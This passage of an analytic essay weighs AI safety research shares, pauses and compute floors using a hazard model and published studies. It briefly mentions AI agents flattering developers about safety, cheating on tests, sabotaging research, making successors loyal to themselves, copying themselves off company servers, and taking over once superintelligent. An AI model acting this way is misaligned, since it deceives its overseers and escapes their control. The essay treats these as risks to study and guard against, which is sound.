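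This is easiest when the research has a number to improve, as with Chen's benchmarks. But a lot of safety research is more like biology or physics, where people have to decide whether an experiment was worth running and what its results mean. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work.

He is less confident about what he calls conceptual research, which experiments can't check. Examples are working out how a future AI system might become dangerous, or judging an overall argument that a system is safe. People can only think and argue about these questions, and experts often disagree about them for a long time.

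Poor evaluation lets through work that looks good but is wrong. For instance, an agent might tell a developer what the developer wants to hear about its safety plan, with no experiment to expose the mistake. Chen and colleagues cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) for the argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets errors pass. Extra research could then do harm, since a developer that trusts a false result may release or build on a model it would otherwise have held back. Gan's formula doesn't account for this harm, because it only allows safety research to lower the hazard.

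Careful human review would catch some of these errors, but people can't review everything the agents produce. The agents in Chen's study proposed 1,601 methods, and one person spending an hour on each would need forty working weeks. Chen and colleagues had the agents write up every method before training and used AI monitors to check the code, so AI did most of the checking too.

Where people have to check the work, Amdahl's law limits how much extra agents can speed it up. Suppose human review and decisions take a fifth of the time on a safety project. Even if agents did everything else instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. Once agents are fast enough that human review and decisions take most of the time, doubling the number of agents barely speeds up the project. The developer could then raise safety's share of its research labor from 25 to 50 percent and learn hardly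 any more.

Anthropic also suggests that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. That hasn't happened in every case. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. But they expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify.

Agents with aims of their own could also spoil the work on purpose.

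One of Carlsmith's replies to the problem of evaluation is that capability research needs good judgment too. Agents that flatter their users or cheat on tests would slow it down, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. But he notes that the solutions might come too late in a fast takeoff, and that mistakes in safety research may do more harm than mistakes in capability research.

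Carlsmith's other reply is that developers can use the research they are able to check to get better at checking the rest. Agents that are good at experiments could test ways of breaking a hard judgment into small parts, or study the internal workings of AI models to learn when to trust them. Much depends on whether experimental work is enough to produce AI that can do all of alignment research as well as top human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that it is. Someone who thinks the important advances are conceptual and must come first would expect developers to get stuck before that point.

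Carlsmith also lists practical obstacles to automating alignment research. The field is young, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Developers might also put too little engineering effort, compute or staff into the automation. He offers no solution to these problems beyond doing the work. A larger safety share would help most directly here because it provides compute and labor, but it doesn't necessarily provide time. Carlsmith considers restraint on capability progress extremely important even if automation succeeds, because doing a huge amount of safety research in the middle of a very fast takeoff would be dangerous.

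### Will the knowledge carry over to stronger models?

In Gan's baseline, safety knowledge keeps its full value for every later model, and Gan notes that the results depend on this. Under this assumption, a year of research at the 5 percent share removes 64 percent of all later hazard. If half of that knowledge stopped applying to stronger models, the same year would remove only 40 percent.

The experiments give mixed evidence on how well methods transfer. Chen and colleagues applied the agents' best methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked on, and the gains persisted. The larger models were also safer in Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations to elicit bad behavior. But nearly all of the original models had two to four billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains survive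 extended training on other tasks.

Wen and colleagues tried the two best ideas from the chat experiment on new kinds of data without changing the methods. The best one scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline on coding. The second scored 0.75 on math but made the results worse on coding, because it relied on the larger model's unaided guesses, which are much weaker for code. They also tested one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect their simple setup was partly responsible, but say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they started with.

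A developer might not need old methods to transfer if its current agents can find new ones for each model. In an early test, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the unfinished model to 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

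The result is encouraging, but the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and the agent was optimizing for the same kind of audit that measured its success. The work also takes time and has to be repeated for every new model. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed developer crosses the upper half of the capability scale in about three months, which leaves little time for that.

Having agents optimize against a benchmark also works only for faults that people already know about. Some faults may first appear in stronger models, or be too minor in today's models to have a benchmark, and then the agents have nothing to optimize. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict such faults from earlier generations, which would depend on how well those predict later ones. Some researchers also worry that a superintelligent AI could take over as soon as it exists, so nobody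 could safely experiment on it first. Carlsmith replies that studying such a system's internals without giving it any tasks should at least be easier to do safely. He also expects superintelligence to bring its own problems, even for a developer that has already automated safety research at the level of top human experts.

Requiring companies to publish their safety research can worsen the transfer problem, because it pushes them to run those experiments on older systems. The findings then have to transfer across a larger gap before they protect anyone from the newest models.

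## Does a larger safety share lower risk as much as a pause?

In Gan's scenario, a larger safety share can lower risk as much as a pause if it delays capability progress by as much. A year-long pause and a cut in capability research that delays progress by a year both lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. A larger safety share that causes no delay lowers it only to between 46 and 58 percent. These figures assume that safety research is productive. If it isn't, cutting capability research to expand it raises the risk. The scenario also omits the option of taking a dangerous model out of use, which a pause allows but a larger safety share doesn't.

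### State risk and step risk

In the hazard formula, safety knowledge *S* scales down whatever the danger would be without it. That underlying danger has two sources, and Gan's full formula shows both:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

*State risk*, *h*(*F*), accrues each month that a model of capability *F* is in use, because people have more chances to misuse the model and it has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. *Step risk*, *k*(*F*), accrues with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself when nobody knows its properties yet. The distinction between state and step risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The pace of capability progress is d*F*/d*t*.

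Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Suppose a stretch of capability carries a total step risk of 0.20 and a state risk of 0.01 a month. A developer that crosses it in 12 months accumulates 0.12 of state risk, so *H* is 0.32 and the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent. Taking 24 months doubles the state risk to 0.24 and leaves the step risk at 0.20, which raises *H* to 0.44 and the chance to 36 percent. The slower path is safer only if safety research cuts its cumulative hazard by more than 27 percent, from 0.44 to below 0.32.

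Delay therefore helps only if *S* grows enough. A pause in training sets d*F*/d*t* to zero, so step risk stops, but the existing model stays in use and state risk continues. A larger safety share makes *S* grow faster. If the compute comes from capability research, the larger share also lowers d*F*/d*t* and adds months of state risk.

How much risk those months add depends on how dangerous the current model is. In the baseline of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, state and step risk each supply half of the hazard at full speed, and three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months of the takeoff period. State risk at the Automated Coder is only about 0.002 a month, and keeping that model in use for a year with no safety progress adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard. A full-speed developer halfway up the capability scale has a model whose state risk is about 0.05 a month,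 and a year with that model would add 0.64.

### Three months of delay, spent in different ways

A fair comparison between a safety share and a pause uses the same delay for both. The figures below come from applying Gan's formulas to two such policies. Gan doesn't report these figures, but the same calculation reproduces Gan's published result for a 25 percent safety share that customers pay for.

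Suppose first that a developer moves 20 points of compute from capability research to safety for the whole takeoff period. Capability research falls to 30 percent, and the takeoff period ends after 21 months instead of 18. With a safety share of 25 percent, the developer learns 1.62 times as fast as at full speed, so it finishes with

*S* = 0.086 × 1.62 × 21.0 = 2.92

At full speed it would finish with 0.086 × 18 = 1.55. The difference of 1.37 reduces the last model's hazard to about a quarter of what it would have been at the same pace with the knowledge gained at full speed.

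Now suppose the developer instead pauses capability research for three months at the Automated Coder and moves that compute to safety. Safety research then gets 55 percent of compute and learning runs 2.16 times as fast, which adds 0.56 to *S*. After the pause, the developer follows the full-speed path three months late. Its compute has grown by 41 percent by then, so capability research needs only 35 percent of it instead of 50. The result depends on how the developer uses the other 15 percentage points.

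| Path | Research / safety / customers (% of compute) | Takeoff period ends | *S* at the end | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50 / 5 / 45 | month 18 | 1.55 | 75% |
| 20 points moved from capability research to safety | 30 / 25 / 45 | month 21 | 2.92 | 36% |
| Three-month pause, then the spare compute goes to customers | 0 / 55 / 45, then 35 / 5 / 60 | month 21 | 2.11 | 55% |
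| Three-month pause, then the spare compute goes to safety | 0 / 55 / 45, then 35 / 20 / 45 | month 21 | 2.87 | 34% |

If the developer returns to a 5 percent safety share after the pause, risk is 55 percent, compared with 36 percent under the larger safety share. But the developer that pauses also gives customers far more compute. When customers get 45 percent of compute in both cases, the pause has slightly lower risk. It ends with a little less safety knowledge but gains more of it early, so the knowledge lowers risk over more of the development path.

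The inputs are too rough for a two-point gap to favor either policy. In this model, most of the benefit comes from the total amount of safety work, and it matters less whether the developer does that work during a pause or alongside slower capability research.

Longer delays favor the pause a little more. If customers get the spare compute during a 12-month pause and the developer then follows the full-speed path, *S* ends at 3.78 and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If safety gets the spare compute, the chance is about 5 percent. To get a year of delay from a constant share, with customers still at 45 percent, the developer would put 7.7 percent of compute into capability research and 47.3 percent into safety. Its chance of catastrophe would be about 8 percent.

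This near-tie assumes that safety knowledge from the weakest model keeps its full value for the strongest, that safety research is never more productive than at the start, and that the Automated Coder is safe enough for waiting to add almost no risk. These assumptions all favor the pause. If safety researchers learn more from stronger models, three months of research on the weakest model are less useful, and a larger safety share throughout takeoff does better.

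A developer that returned capability research to 50 percent after a three-month pause would make up most of the lost time and finish only 1.1 months late. The pause in the table therefore already includes a continuing limit on research compute to preserve the delay.

### What a year of delay buys

Gan's own results cover more policies. The table gives the results for the baseline, in which the developer runs at full speed until the policy applies.

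| Policy | Longest delay to any capability level | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | none | 75% |
| Safety share of 14.8%, paid for by customers | none | 58% |
| Same cost to customers, with more of the safety work done early | none | 51% |
| Safety share of 25%, paid for by customers | none | 46% |
| Compute floors: 7.7% capability research, 25% safety, 67.3% customers | 12 months | 16% |
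| 12-month pause at the start, research compute to safety, then the full-speed path a year late | 12 months | 15% |
| 12-month pause from month 1.5, research compute to safety, then 50% capability research again | 12 months | 20% |
| 12-month pause from month 10, all compute to customers | 12 months | 63% |
| Cap on monthly hazard | 12 months | 65% |

Gan limits the loss to 11.5 percent of the services that customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent reaches that limit and leaves a 58 percent risk. Varying the share over time lowers the risk to 51 percent for the same loss, and every capability still arrives on its full-speed date.

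Letting this developer also cut capability research barely helps at the same budget. The best such rule that Gan found lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point, even if customers can't use the compute that research gives up. With three times the budget, the extra reduction is 2 to 8 points, depending on how much additional compute customers can use. Moving compute from customers to safety does them little harm at first, but each further cut harms them more.

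The compute floors and the pauses that move research compute to safety reduce risk much more than any of these, and all of them delay capability progress by a year. A pause that sends all the compute to customers causes the same delay but cuts the risk by only 12 points. Its developer learns at half the usual speed during the pause, and by month 10 the model it keeps in use is more dangerous.

The cap on monthly hazard is the scenario's closest equivalent to a conditional pause, because it does nothing until the hazard reaches a set level. The developer then slows down just enough to stay at the cap and moves the freed compute to safety. At full speed, the hazard would reach the cap after 13 months. The cap takes as much time as the floors but cuts risk by only 10.5 points, compared with 58.6 for the floors. Most of its delay comes when the model in use is already dangerous, so the additional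 months add a lot of state risk.

The poor result in Gan's simulation is for a rule that limits only the pace of development and starts late, so it doesn't show that conditional pauses work badly in general. The dangerous model also stays in use in the simulation. Under the kind of commitment Karnofsky describes, a developer without the required safeguards would stop offering the model, and wouldn't even store it, until the safeguards were in place.

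The 75 percent starting probability comes from the AI Futures Project, and other estimates are lower. Gan cites a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, the front-loaded safety work that customers pay for leaves a 14 percent risk instead of 51. By the same proportional scaling, the year-long pause at the start would leave about 3 percent and the compute floors about 4. The ranking doesn't change, but a year of delay prevents about 20 percentage points of risk instead of about 60, and the drawbacks of delay are just as large.

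### If safety research produces nothing

The ranking does change if safety research doesn't work. *S* then stays at zero, and the hazard formula reduces to state risk and step risk. The compute floors add a year of delay, which leaves step risk unchanged but adds state risk at every capability level. The floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points, to about 80 percent, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Requiring developers to use older models for AI research, with a lag that causes the same delay, raises it by 16.8 points, because the lag slows progress most when the models are strongest.

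In this case, a 25 percent safety share drawn from customer services does not change the risk, because it causes no delay and so adds no exposure. Customers lose services for no benefit.

An early pause lowers the risk even if safety research is useless. The developer accumulates 0.028 of additional hazard during a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder. When it resumes with a 50 percent research share, it has more compute at every capability level than it would have had at full speed, so it progresses twice as fast at the first level and about 35 percent faster at the last. It spends less time with the most dangerous models in use, which avoids 0.201 of hazard. On net, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points.

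This benefit comes entirely from moving through the dangerous levels faster. It depends on Gan's assumption that training a stronger model carries the same step risk however fast the developer gets there. If haste makes each step more dangerous, for example because there is less time to test each new model, the catch-up after a pause could add risk. Starting the pause late also removes the benefit. If safety research is useless, a 12-month pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, and one that begins at month 15 raises it by 7.7 points.

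Gan also tests ten versions of how safety research might work. Some change its productivity, and others let it improve with more capable models, lose half its value as capability rises, or speed up capability research. In two versions, danger continues after the takeoff period. In every version, Gan sets each policy to cause a year of delay, holds the full-speed risk at 75 percent, and starts the pauses on their best dates.

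Across the ten versions, the compute floors lower the risk by 15 to 71 points, and the pause with safety work lowers it by 21 to 68. The floors do better in eight versions, by 3 to 10 points. The pause does better when safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, and the two are almost equal when it is half as productive. A 25 percent safety share paid for by customers lowers the risk by 7 to 44 points.

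After the pause in these tests, the developer returns to 50 percent capability research and a 5 percent safety share, while the floors keep safety at 25 percent to the end. The floors' advantage therefore comes partly from comparing them with a developer that stops prioritizing safety once the pause ends. The advantage is largest, at almost 10 points, when a fifth of safety compute also advances capability.

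### How much rests on one judgment

The scenario can show how a larger safety share and a pause compare for someone who already accepts the judgment that a year at the starting level would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. It isn't evidence that slowing down works, because Gan fitted it to that judgment.

That figure also reflects more than the effect of research. The AI Futures Project gave it "for the sake of example", as the risk that might remain under a government cap. Under such a cap, a company could also lower its risk by using safer but more expensive designs, spending more on monitoring its AI systems or withdrawing a model that misbehaves. Some of the fall from 75 to 40 percent would come from those measures. Gan's fit attributes the whole fall to a year of research, which probably makes the research look more productive than the AI Futures Project's judgment implies.

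Running Gan's fitting equation in reverse shows how much this matters. Each row of the table makes a different assumption about what the year at the starting level would achieve, and every row keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

| Risk left by a year at the starting level | Later hazard that a month of safety research removes | Risk left by compute floors | Risk left by a 12-month pause with safety work |
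|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Gan's fit) | 8.3% | 16% | 20% |
| 57% | 4.2% | 40% | 40% |
| 67% | 2.1% | 60% | 54% |
| 76% | 0% | 80% | 70% |

If a year would cut the risk only to 67 percent, the floors should leave it at 60 percent, nearly four times as high as in the baseline. Weaker safety research reduces the pause's benefit less than the floors' benefit, because some of the pause's benefit comes from growing compute. A policymaker who is unsure how well safety research works therefore has some reason to prefer an early pause. But in the bottom rows, most of the risk remains under either policy, and the early pause helps mainly because the developer rushes afterward, which few people would choose as a safety measure.

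Gan's scenario could also be too pessimistic, since its baseline holds the productivity of safety research constant. If that productivity triples by the end of the takeoff period, the remaining risk is 12 percent with the floors and 20 percent with the pause. Nearly all of the improvement over the baseline comes with the floors, which keep funding safety work after the models improve.

### The case for a much longer halt

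If safety research is unproductive, a year's delay may be far too short, because a cap on hazard has to slow the developer until safety knowledge catches up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the cap that causes a year of delay in the baseline causes 25 months of delay if safety research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In those cases, a government can't keep a promise of both low risk and a delay of no more than a year.

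A longer initial pause makes up for less productive safety research. Suppose safety research has a quarter of its fitted productivity, and the developer pauses at the Automated Coder, moves its research compute to safety, and then follows the full-speed path on a delayed schedule. By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe is 56 percent with a one-year pause and about 12 percent with a five-year pause, because the longer pause gives the developer far more safety knowledge by the time it trains its first dangerous model.

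The strongest argument for a long halt is therefore that nobody knows how productive safety research is, and a long halt leaves more time in case it is slow. Raising the safety share can't protect against this as well, because even a share of 100 percent makes learning only 2.74 times as fast as at full speed, and learning more than that takes more time.

No single country can halt for that long if its rivals don't. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years or even decades, and would also leave time to work out regulations that are hard to get right quickly, such as outside assessments of each company's risk. The argument for a long halt therefore mostly supports an agreement, and is much weaker for a single company acting alone.

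The safety of a long halt also depends on the model that stays in use. The five-year figure relies on the low state risk that Gan assigns to the Automated Coder, less than 3 percent a year in total. If safety research produced nothing, the same five-year halt followed by the full-speed path would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 78 percent. This increase is small compared with the possible gain, but it would be much larger if the halt started later, with a more dangerous model.

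A long early halt also gives up the help with safety research and governance that the AI Futures Project expects from smarter AIs. Someone who expects most safety progress to come from those AIs would want a shorter early halt and more time later, while someone who doubts they will be trustworthy enough to help would want to stop sooner.

### The case for going faster

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in the opposite direction in their working paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). As Gan describes it, they separate risk that accrues with time (state risk) from risk that accrues with progress, and show that faster technological development can lower the total. If a society stops at a dangerous level of technology, it keeps accumulating state risk that it could have reduced by getting through the dangerous period sooner. Growth can also make people more willing to pay for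 safety, since additional consumption is worth less to them as they get richer.

The result for worthless safety research is one case of this argument. If the extra time produces no knowledge, slower progress adds months of exposure and leaves the steps the same. The argument implies that slowing capability progress isn't a benefit in itself, though it doesn't imply that safety research is bad.

In Gan's scenario, a developer with a 14.8 percent safety share slightly lowers risk by slowing capability research, as long as safety research is at least 16 percent as productive as in the baseline. At that level, a month of research at the usual 5 percent share removes about 1.4 percent of later hazard. If a month of safety research achieves less than that, slowing down no longer lowers risk in this scenario, and any extra safety compute is better taken from customers. At the baseline productivity,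 a percentage point of compute taken from capability research cuts hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers, because the slower pace also gives safety knowledge more time to grow.

The case for speed also depends on the danger ending. In Gan's baseline, it ends once AI outperforms top human experts, for instance because such an AI, if people still control it, can help align its successors. If state risk continues afterward, finishing early helps less, and the knowledge gained during a slower takeoff keeps reducing risk. The compute floors then lower the risk by 64 points instead of 59.

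According to Gan, Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single thing that advances faster or slower. A safety share changes the direction of research as well as its speed. If customers pay for the safety compute, capability progress doesn't slow at all, so the argument for speed is no reason to oppose a safety share. That argument does apply to compute floors, to a safety share taken from capability research, and to late pauses.

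### Withdrawing a dangerous model

These comparisons all leave out the option of withdrawing a dangerous model. Suppose a company catches its AI trying to make the next model loyal to that AI instead of to people. The AI Futures Project says slowing down would probably help, but that the company should withdraw the model and wait until it has good safeguards.

Withdrawing the strongest model and returning to an older, weaker one acts directly on *h*(*F*) in the hazard formula, because the older model's state risk replaces the stronger model's. A larger safety share can only raise *S*, and a pause in training can only set d*F*/d*t* to zero. Gan's scenario doesn't allow withdrawal, since it always counts the strongest model as in use.

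Going back to an earlier model can lower risk much faster than a larger safety share. In the scenario, the model halfway up the capability scale has a state risk of about 5 percent a month at full speed. With the same safety knowledge, the Automated Coder would have a state risk of about 0.06 percent a month, so going back to it would cut the risk by a factor of about 80. If the developer instead kept using the more dangerous model and put all of its compute into safety research, it would need almost 19 months to cut the state risk that much, and it would be exposed to the model the whole time.

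This comparison assumes that withdrawal works, but it wouldn't if the model had already copied itself to computers outside the company's control or if thieves had taken its weights. An older model might have the same fault without having shown it, and the company would have to check any code or training data that the withdrawn model had produced for its successors. A developer that relies on its strongest model for most of its research would also lose much of its automated research labor at once.

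A conditional pause doesn't automatically include withdrawal either. To stop state risk, the commitment has to cover internal use as well as training and release.

Safety research still matters when a company withdraws a model. It can find the fault that leads to the withdrawal, and it may produce the safeguards that let the company bring the model back. Some of the reserved compute can also go toward monitoring the models that remain in use.

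## Should the safety share start high or rise as danger approaches?

In Gan's scenario, the safety share of compute should start high and fall, even though most of the danger comes late. Safety knowledge gained early reduces risk from then on, and customers lose the least from safety compute at the start. The argument for waiting is stronger if more capable models are much better safety researchers, or if lessons from weak models stop applying to strong ones. Waiting is also risky, because a pause that begins in the last two months of an 18-month takeoff period can leave the world worse off than no pause.

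### The case for a rising share

At full speed, the hazard in the scenario rises from about 0.005 a month at the Automated Coder to 1.2 a month at the end. A month at that final rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. A developer that spreads its safety compute evenly therefore uses much of it while its models are still fairly harmless. Stronger models should also make better safety researchers, so letting the safety share rise with capability seems natural.

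The AI Futures Project objects to a constant research share for a similar reason, since most of the time gained comes at low capability levels, where the group thinks time is worth least. But it says more time at low levels may be good if companies can't stop rivals from stealing their models or training on the outputs, because the rivals would then have only a weak model to copy.

This objection is about when the extra time arrives. A rising safety share moves effort to the end of the takeoff period but may add hardly any time there. A full-speed developer takes three months to cross the upper half of the capability scale. If it put all of its compute into safety research for those three months, at the baseline productivity it would learn enough to halve the hazard about once. Someone who thinks late safety research is the most valuable kind therefore needs a late slowdown as well as a larger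 safety share.

### Why early research protects more

A month of research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so its value depends on how much hazard remains. Cumulative hazard over the whole takeoff period is 1.39, which corresponds to the 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A month of research at the start cuts this by about 0.11. By month 15, the remaining hazard is 1.05, and a month of research cuts it by 0.09. By month 17, a month of research cuts it by only 0.05.

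That is a fairly small penalty for waiting until month 15. The larger reason to start early is that giving ten percentage points of compute to safety takes much less from customers at the start than later. In the scenario, total compute grows eightfold in 18 months, and each unit serves customers ten times as well by the end. The developer still learns just as much from ten points at the start, because learning in the baseline depends on the safety share and not on the number of chips.

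Gan shows that under these conditions the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall throughout, as long as neither is at a limit. Compute growth alone, net of a 3 percent annual discount on later services, makes the best ratio fall by at least 10 percent a month. The best detailed schedule that Gan found for a modest customer budget starts with more than a third of compute in safety and lowers the share in steps to the 5 percent minimum by the middle of the capability scale, around month 15. The number of safety chips changes much less than the share, since 5 percent of the compute in month 18 is slightly more than a third of the total compute at the start.

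The formulas also give a result for a rising schedule, though Gan doesn't report it. The table compares three cases in which customers lose about the same amount of service, roughly 10 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period. Capability research keeps 50 percent of compute in each case, so no capability is delayed.

| Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
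|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line with capability, from 5% to 25% | 67% |
| Constant at 13% | 60% |
| 23% for the first 12 months, then 5% | 54% |

The rising schedule does worst because capability grows slowly at first. After a year, the developer is only 29 percent of the way up the capability scale, and its safety share is still 11 percent. The share reaches 15 percent in month 15, then rises to 25 percent over the next three months, when little time is left to learn anything.

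Starting high also works better when some of the compute comes from capability research. With a customer budget three times that in Gan's main comparison, the best schedule cuts capability research most at the start and restores it to 50 percent after 15 percent of the scale. The early cut delays every later capability, so safety knowledge has longer to build up before each one, and the extra exposure comes from the weakest models.

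### What would reverse the result

The best ratio of safety to customer compute could rise only if the productivity of safety research grew faster than the value of customer services. Gan derives that this productivity would have to rise more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period, so a threefold rise can't reverse the ratio's decline at any date.

Passing that minimum isn't enough, because it leaves out compute growth and the shrinking amount of hazard still ahead. If safety research productivity rises smoothly with capability, then under Gan's full condition it must rise about fifteenfold for the ratio to increase at any point on the full-speed path, and far more for the ratio to increase at the beginning. Nobody has measured how fast safety research will improve, so a rise of that size can't be ruled out. By comparison, capability research in the scenario becomes ten times as productive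 over the same period.

The result also depends on how Gan values services and models learning. Gan's customer budget weights a unit of services equally at every date. In growth models by the economist Charles Jones and by Aschenbrenner, however, a richer society cares less about extra consumption, so it moves resources toward safety as it grows. The baseline also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff period, so the later research is done, the less it can protect.

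The assumption that learning depends on the share of compute may matter most. If the part of safety research that needs compute improves with the number of chips instead, waiting becomes more attractive, because the developer will have far more chips later. Gan finds that if this part grows with the square root of total compute, the effect of compute growth cancels out. Early work then keeps two advantages, because more of the hazard is still ahead and the services that customers give up are of lower quality.

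### What a month of delay is worth

A pause adds time as well as research, so it needs its own accounting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* values a month of pause as

value = *m* × *A* − *w*

A one-month pause reduces the total hazard by *m* × *A* − *w*, where *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, *m* is the safety knowledge that the month adds, and *w* is the hazard of keeping the current model in use for that month. If the pause moves research compute to safety, *m* is 0.186. For a pause at the start, the reduction is 0.186 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.255, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 68 percent.

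The table applies the formula to later dates. Its last column gives the risk that remains after a 12-month pause, if the developer then follows the rest of the full-speed path a year late.

| Pause starts in month | Hazard still ahead (*A*) | Hazard of standing still, per month (*w*) | Value of one month | Risk after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.255 | 15% |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.245 | 19% |
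| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.211 | 31% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.143 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.088 | 0.082 | 63% |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.060 | 81% |

The value of an additional month falls slowly for a year and then drops sharply. By month 17, the model in use is so dangerous that using it for another month adds more hazard than the research removes, and a year-long pause raises the risk from 75 to 81 percent.

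The value of a pause turns negative at month 16.7 if the developer moves its research compute to safety, at month 15.9 if safety keeps its usual share, and at month 14.8 if the compute all goes to customers. These dates assume that the developer doesn't speed up afterward to recover the lost time. They also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the danger, so they are better read as a warning about the last few months of a takeoff than as dates to plan around.

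### When waiting pays

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also tests the two main reasons to pause later. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained early from weak models may lose its value over time. Each case below assumes a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety, and a 75 percent risk if development continues at full speed.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk from the best start |
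|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0.0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0.0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

If productivity is constant and knowledge lasts, the developer should pause immediately. Tripling productivity doesn't change that, because a one-year pause at the start removes about 89 percent of later hazard if knowledge lasts. More productive research would have little left to remove, and waiting exposes people to the hazard in the meantime. If half of the knowledge fades but productivity stays constant, the best start is two months later, for a gain of only 0.03 points.

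Waiting is worthwhile only with both changes. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause lowers the risk to 27 percent instead of 30.

In these cases, pausing too late raises risk more than pausing too early. In the case most favorable to waiting, a developer that pauses at once has a risk about 3 percentage points higher than if it had waited. If knowledge does last, the same formulas give a developer that waits until month 9.2 a risk of about 24 percent instead of 15. A developer that doesn't know which case it is in therefore has a reason to start early, though a weaker one if productivity could rise tenfold or more, which these cases don't cover.

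### Bostrom's case for a later pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and be ready to pause briefly before fully deploying it.

Bostrom's argument depends on when safety researchers learn fastest. Before AGI exists, they have to work on weaker precursors without knowing which designs will matter. Once they have AGI, they can run it under constraints, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year, until the easy problems run out. In his models, the best policy is therefore often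 to pause for months or a few years once AGI is available. In some cases it is to reach AGI sooner, so that the windfall begins earlier.

Gan's paper takes up this idea directly and includes cases with rising productivity because of it. But in Bostrom's model, any catastrophe happens when someone launches the system, and the main loss from waiting is the people who die of disease and old age in the meantime. In Gan's model, danger also builds up during development, from every model in use and every new step in capability.

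This difference determines how much a late pause can achieve. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed developer has already run a risk of 29 percent by month 15 and 52 percent by month 17. Safety researchers couldn't undo that even if they solved the problem completely in month 17. An immediate pause leaves a total risk of 15 percent if the knowledge gained lasts. If Bostrom is right that little can go wrong before launch, late research is as useful as early research.

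Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI-capable systems exist. When he doubles the death rate during the pause, to 1 in 20 a year, the best pause gets only modestly shorter. But in Gan's scenario, the hazard of standing still in month 15 is about twelve times that doubled rate.

Bostrom also asks a different question, because he counts only the interests of people alive today, for whom a successful launch could mean much longer and better lives. Delay therefore has a serious downside in his models even when it makes AI safer. In a note on the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyze the timing that minimizes existential risk, but left this for future work that "might never get done".

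The advice to hurry toward AGI depends on that choice. If the only aim were to lower the risk at launch, his models would give no reason to rush, since safety improves before AGI too, just more slowly. The advice to pause afterward holds up better, because it comes from the windfall. Someone who cares only about risk could still accept both pieces of advice if rivals limit the total delay, since a delay of only a year, for example, is best used when researchers learn the most.

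### Ramps and triggers

Gan's results support starting with a high safety share, then holding or lowering it. Even a constant share provides more safety compute as total compute grows, which partly addresses the concern that safety effort should rise with danger.

There may still be good administrative reasons to start with a low share. The AI Futures Project, for example, wants to try out its safety floor before raising it. But that is a reason to raise the share as soon as the arrangement works. If the increase were tied to capability instead, the share would stay low for most of the first year, even if the trial succeeded in month two.

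A conditional pause starts only when a trigger is met, so its value depends on how early that happens. If a developer pauses for 12 months when the monthly hazard reaches the cap in Gan's scenario, about 4.9 percent, the pause starts in month 13 and the final risk is about 36 percent. If slow tests delay the pause to month 16, the risk is 63 percent, and a delay to month 17 raises it to 81 percent. Setting the safety share too low for three months would do much less harm.

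A late trigger also does less harm if the developer stops *using* the model during the pause, as Bostrom's argument more or less assumes. If the developer could contain the model perfectly, so that the pause itself added no hazard, a year-long pause from month 17 would leave a risk of about 55 percent instead of 81. That would still be far worse than an early pause, but it would help.

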